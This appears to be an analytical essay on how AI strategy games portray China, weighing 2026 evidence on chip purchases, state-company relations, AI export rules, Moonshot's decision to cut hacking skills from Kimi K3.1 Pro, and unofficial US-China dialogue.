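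There is some evidence of real concern in China about dangerous AI. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the hacking abilities of models like Anthropic's Mythos worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to try to build their own versions. Players in Intelligence Rising also portrayed China as worried about dangerous AI while trying to build it.

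Susan Thornton, a former American diplomat, writes in *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), an essay collection from the National Committee on American Foreign Policy, that China sees the United States as racing ahead with few constraints. She adds that this view "may be self-serving as China is behind". A country that is behind has the most to gain if everyone slows down. China's leaders could still believe their own warnings, but an offer to accept limits that hurt China more than the United States would be a better test of their sincerity, and neither of Xinhua's accounts contains one.

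### The chips that China did not buy

Washington eased its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip around the May summit, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. The H200 is the most advanced AI chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence. A player who believes that Beijing is desperately racing to build AGI would have China buy as many as possible, because any American lab would do the same.

Few real orders came. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the licensed chips were still not moving. Two months later, Bessent attributed a "paucity of orders" to China's effort to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. In the NCAFP collection, Amanda Hsiao, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, writes that Beijing was also ambivalent about buying, partly because it feared that the chips would create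 new security vulnerabilities.

Declining the chips is better evidence than a speech because it presumably slows Chinese labs down. It suggests that China's leaders will accept slower progress now to depend less on the United States later, and it counts against the idea of a sprint lasting a year or two. It does not refute Jamestown, since a government could want AGI very much and still expect a long contest in which imported chips are a weakness.

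The sacrifice may also be smaller than it looks. In November the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, which implies that some had been doing so. The shortage of computing power has also had some benefits. Yutong Zhang, president of the Chinese lab Moonshot, said, "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" (Fortune, 2026). Zhang said this had forced the company to concentrate on fundamental research and efficiency.

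### Whether state and company act as one

The Chinese government and company teams in Intelligence Rising usually sat together and followed the same plan. The real Chinese state has the power to impose such a plan. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, the financial company founded by Alibaba's Jack Ma, two days before trading was to begin, and the next year they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position. But these interventions also show that the companies' aims differed from the government's.

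AI exports show the same tension in a milder form. In July 2026 Reuters reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The much gentler October draft did not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and the commerce ministry promised that most AI technology would remain freely exportable, with simpler licences for open-source exports. Companies that sell abroad may have bargained for these terms, or the ministry may equally have wanted them from the start, because Beijing is courting other countries with open-source AI.

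Moonshot and the Chinese state seem to have different interests on chips, if an American accusation is correct. OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026) reports that in July the US government accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips and of secretly copying an Anthropic model through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If Moonshot smuggled American chips while its government hesitated over legal ones, it was pursuing its own plan, unless officials had quietly approved.

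The Chinese government publicly took the companies' side. A commerce ministry statement translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, urged Washington to drop its "hegemonic thinking" and stop defaming Chinese enterprises. In the same passage, the ministry asked for more dialogue on AI. A human player would probably choose one tone or the other.

### Who decided to make Kimi K3.1 Pro a worse hacker

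On 23 October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights, the files needed to run and modify it, it planned to publish. The company had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives Moonshot's results on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
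|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. They also moved the model from above DeepSeek's rival open model to below it. That fits Moonshot's stated aim of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The new model was still far better at hacking than the old one.

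Neither article mentions an order from the state, and Moonshot presented the decision as its own. The ministries had proposed their controls on malware tools only a week earlier. That is too little time to filter the data and retrain a model of nearly 3 trillion parameters, so the published draft cannot have been the cause. Officials could have expressed their wishes privately. But DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, according to the Asia Society, and a general order to weaken hacking skills should have applied to it at least as much. Moonshot also had reasons to please foreigners, since Washington was accusing it of theft and customers abroad were deciding whether to trust it.

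Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 4 November, 11 days before the consultation on the draft closed. The draft could restrict exports of models above 2 trillion parameters, but it exempted technology already made public through open-source releases. Perhaps officials knew and did not mind, or perhaps the company simply kept to its schedule. Either way, Moonshot does not appear to have been waiting for the government to tell it what to do.

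A Western player who had a Chinese lab voluntarily weaken its own model would have been right, but might have faced complaints of mirror-imaging because the move resembles Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview. A player who credited Beijing with the lab's decision would have been guessing.

DeepSeek may be closer to the single team that represents China in the games. The Asia Society describes it as a company without a conventional business model, whose value depends partly on the expectation of state support. A brief for DeepSeek should therefore differ from one for Moonshot, and a general "Chinese company" role is likely to misrepresent at least one of them.

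### The four traits against the record

| Trait in the games | What the record shows | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Careful about AI safety | Repeated calls for human control and proposed limits on hacking tools, but no offer to accept a limit that favours the United States | Supported as a stated aim |
| State and company act as one | A powerful state, but companies with their own interests in chips, exports and open models | Contradicted in ordinary times |
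| Consistent | Steady support for dialogue from May to November 2026 | Supported over months, untestable over a decade |
| Ready to strike when behind | China is behind, but no rival has been close to a decisive lead | Untestable |

The mark for unity applies only in ordinary times. A state that can cancel a listing two days before trading could probably take command of a lab within days if its leaders thought the country was in danger. Players who merged the two teams late in the game, when one side was about to win, may have been more accurate than those who merged them in the first round.

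China's statements were similar over seven months, but that is a small sample beside a game that covers ten years or more, and China had the same leader throughout. Its conduct has been less steady than its language. Hsiao describes "multiple rounds of chicken" in 2025, when both governments used sweeping export controls. China later suspended its controls on rare earths until November 2026. She thinks Beijing is unwilling to offer much because it expects Washington to return to confrontation eventually. If she is right, Chinese leaders share the players' opinion of American reliability, which partly supports how players had Beijing treat American promises.

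*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) gives the best reason to doubt any forecast of the last trait. In one paper in the collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about a rival's AI, whether or not those beliefs are true. Leaders who fear that a rival is about to gain the means to disarm them could attack first. In another paper, Miles Brundage warns that a state with that fear may feel it has no choice. China has been behind in AI for years without attacking anyone over it, but nobody has yet given it reason to think it was about to lose for good. No public text describes how Chinese leaders would recognise that moment or what their advisers would tell them.

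### How far to trust a public statement

Dismissing official statements as propaganda would be a mistake, as American analysts learned in 1998 after discounting the BJP's election platform. But official statements can also be deceptive. In September 1962 the Soviet government announced that it had no need to station missiles in any other country, such as Cuba, while the missiles were on their way there.

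One difference is that the BJP had made its promise to voters and coalition partners who could punish it for backing down, whereas the Soviet announcement was aimed at an enemy that Moscow wanted to keep calm. "Always under human control" is closer to the Soviet announcement, because Xi said it to Trump and Xinhua published it in English. It commits China to nothing that anyone could inspect, and China could abandon it without penalty, so a leader could say it whether or not he intended to keep it.

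Statements also describe what a government intends when it has time to think. In a crisis, Chinese leaders would have only hours, poor information and perhaps a commander asking for permission to fire. They might find that they could not have both human control and a quick defence, and no official text ranks one above the other. An organiser can learn more from choices that involved a sacrifice, such as not buying the chips, although those were also made in calm periods.

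### When Chinese participants speak for China

The obvious way to improve these portrayals of China is to ask Chinese people. No organisers of AI games have so far reported that a Chinese official or scholar played Beijing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues held one game in Singapore but do not say how it differed from the others. In the Chinese navy's games in Nanjing, officers have the difficult role of playing Americans.

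Unofficial talks come closer. R. David Edelman, writing in Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, recalls that about five years earlier serious defence officials in both capitals were nearly convinced that the other country was putting AI in charge of its nuclear weapons, or close to it. Experts widely understood at the time that AI was unreliable. Each side caricatured its rival by combining the worst of the technology with the worst it could imagine of the other country.

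Edelman credits private experts from both countries with keeping a conversation going when official contact had stopped. Xi and Biden then agreed on human control of nuclear weapons in 2024. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run unofficial talks on AI and security for several years. Edelman's essay does not name the participants or describe any scenario they worked through, so readers cannot tell which arguments persuaded whom, and the two governments may have had other reasons to agree. Still, the account fits the finding by Eyal and her colleagues that asking people for their views works better than trying to imagine them.

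Such talks are often confidential, and some may have included unreported role-play. Essays by Chinese scholars are easier to examine. The NCAFP collection, published just before the May summit, includes two. Su Liuqiang, of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, lists Beijing's priorities as "Trade, Technology, and Taiwan". By technology he means looser American export controls, and AI safety is not on his list. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, does write about AI risk, but his main proposal concerns nuclear weapons. He wants China and the United States to persuade other nuclear states to adopt principles on human control and escalation.

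Thornton's essay in the same collection is broader. She worries about AI-directed attacks, mass unemployment, financial panic, the loss of privacy and "the emasculation of humanity". None of the three writes about a race to superintelligence, the subject of most AI strategy games. Two Chinese scholars are a tiny sample, and they were writing before a trade summit, which partly determined their topics. But a Western player who portrays Beijing as mainly concerned about loss of control over AI should at least wonder why Su did not mention it when asked about the government's agenda.

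Su's essay also shows the limits of asking a Chinese source. He gives the official position, that China wants Washington to ease access to American technology. But Hsiao, who works for a Western firm, explains that Beijing was reluctant to buy the chips it had been offered. Su may have disagreed with her, not known about this reluctance, or thought it unwise to mention it in an American publication. On this point, a game organiser would have written a more faithful brief from Hsiao's account than from Su's.

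Chinese scholars at state-supported institutions have good reasons to stay close to official policy, particularly when foreigners are recording what they say. A Chinese player might refuse to portray Beijing attacking Taiwan, a minister lying to Xi, or a company defying the party, even if each seemed likely. The organisers would then record a calm and united China, and could easily mistake the player's caution for inside knowledge. American participants, especially serving officials, are cautious too, but they can usually portray a foolish president without risking their careers.

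Chinese sources can also repeat American opinions. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that AI risk could become a shared concern above the rivalry between China and the United States, and supports this with the views of Thomas Friedman, a New York Times columnist. The author may well agree with Friedman, but an American organiser who uses the commentary as independent evidence of Chinese thinking would be relying partly on an American's opinions.

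Organisers can reduce the pressure by asking Chinese scholars to review a game instead of playing in it. A scholar could read the transcript of a game in which Westerners played Beijing and mark the moves that seemed wrong, without having to say what Xi would have done instead. Several scholars could do this anonymously, and the organisers could count how often they objected to the same move. Chinese researchers who live abroad could mark the same transcript. They can speak more freely, though their knowledge may be out of date. If both groups objected to the company handing its plans to the government in the first round, caution would be a poor explanation for the objection, because a cautious scholar would have left that move unmarked.

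Chinese participants could also play Washington, a role in which they could speak frankly with less risk. Their portrayal would show what they expect the United States to do, which players need to know to portray Beijing faithfully. Edelman's officials could have discovered in an afternoon that each side thought the other was about to give a machine control of its nuclear weapons.
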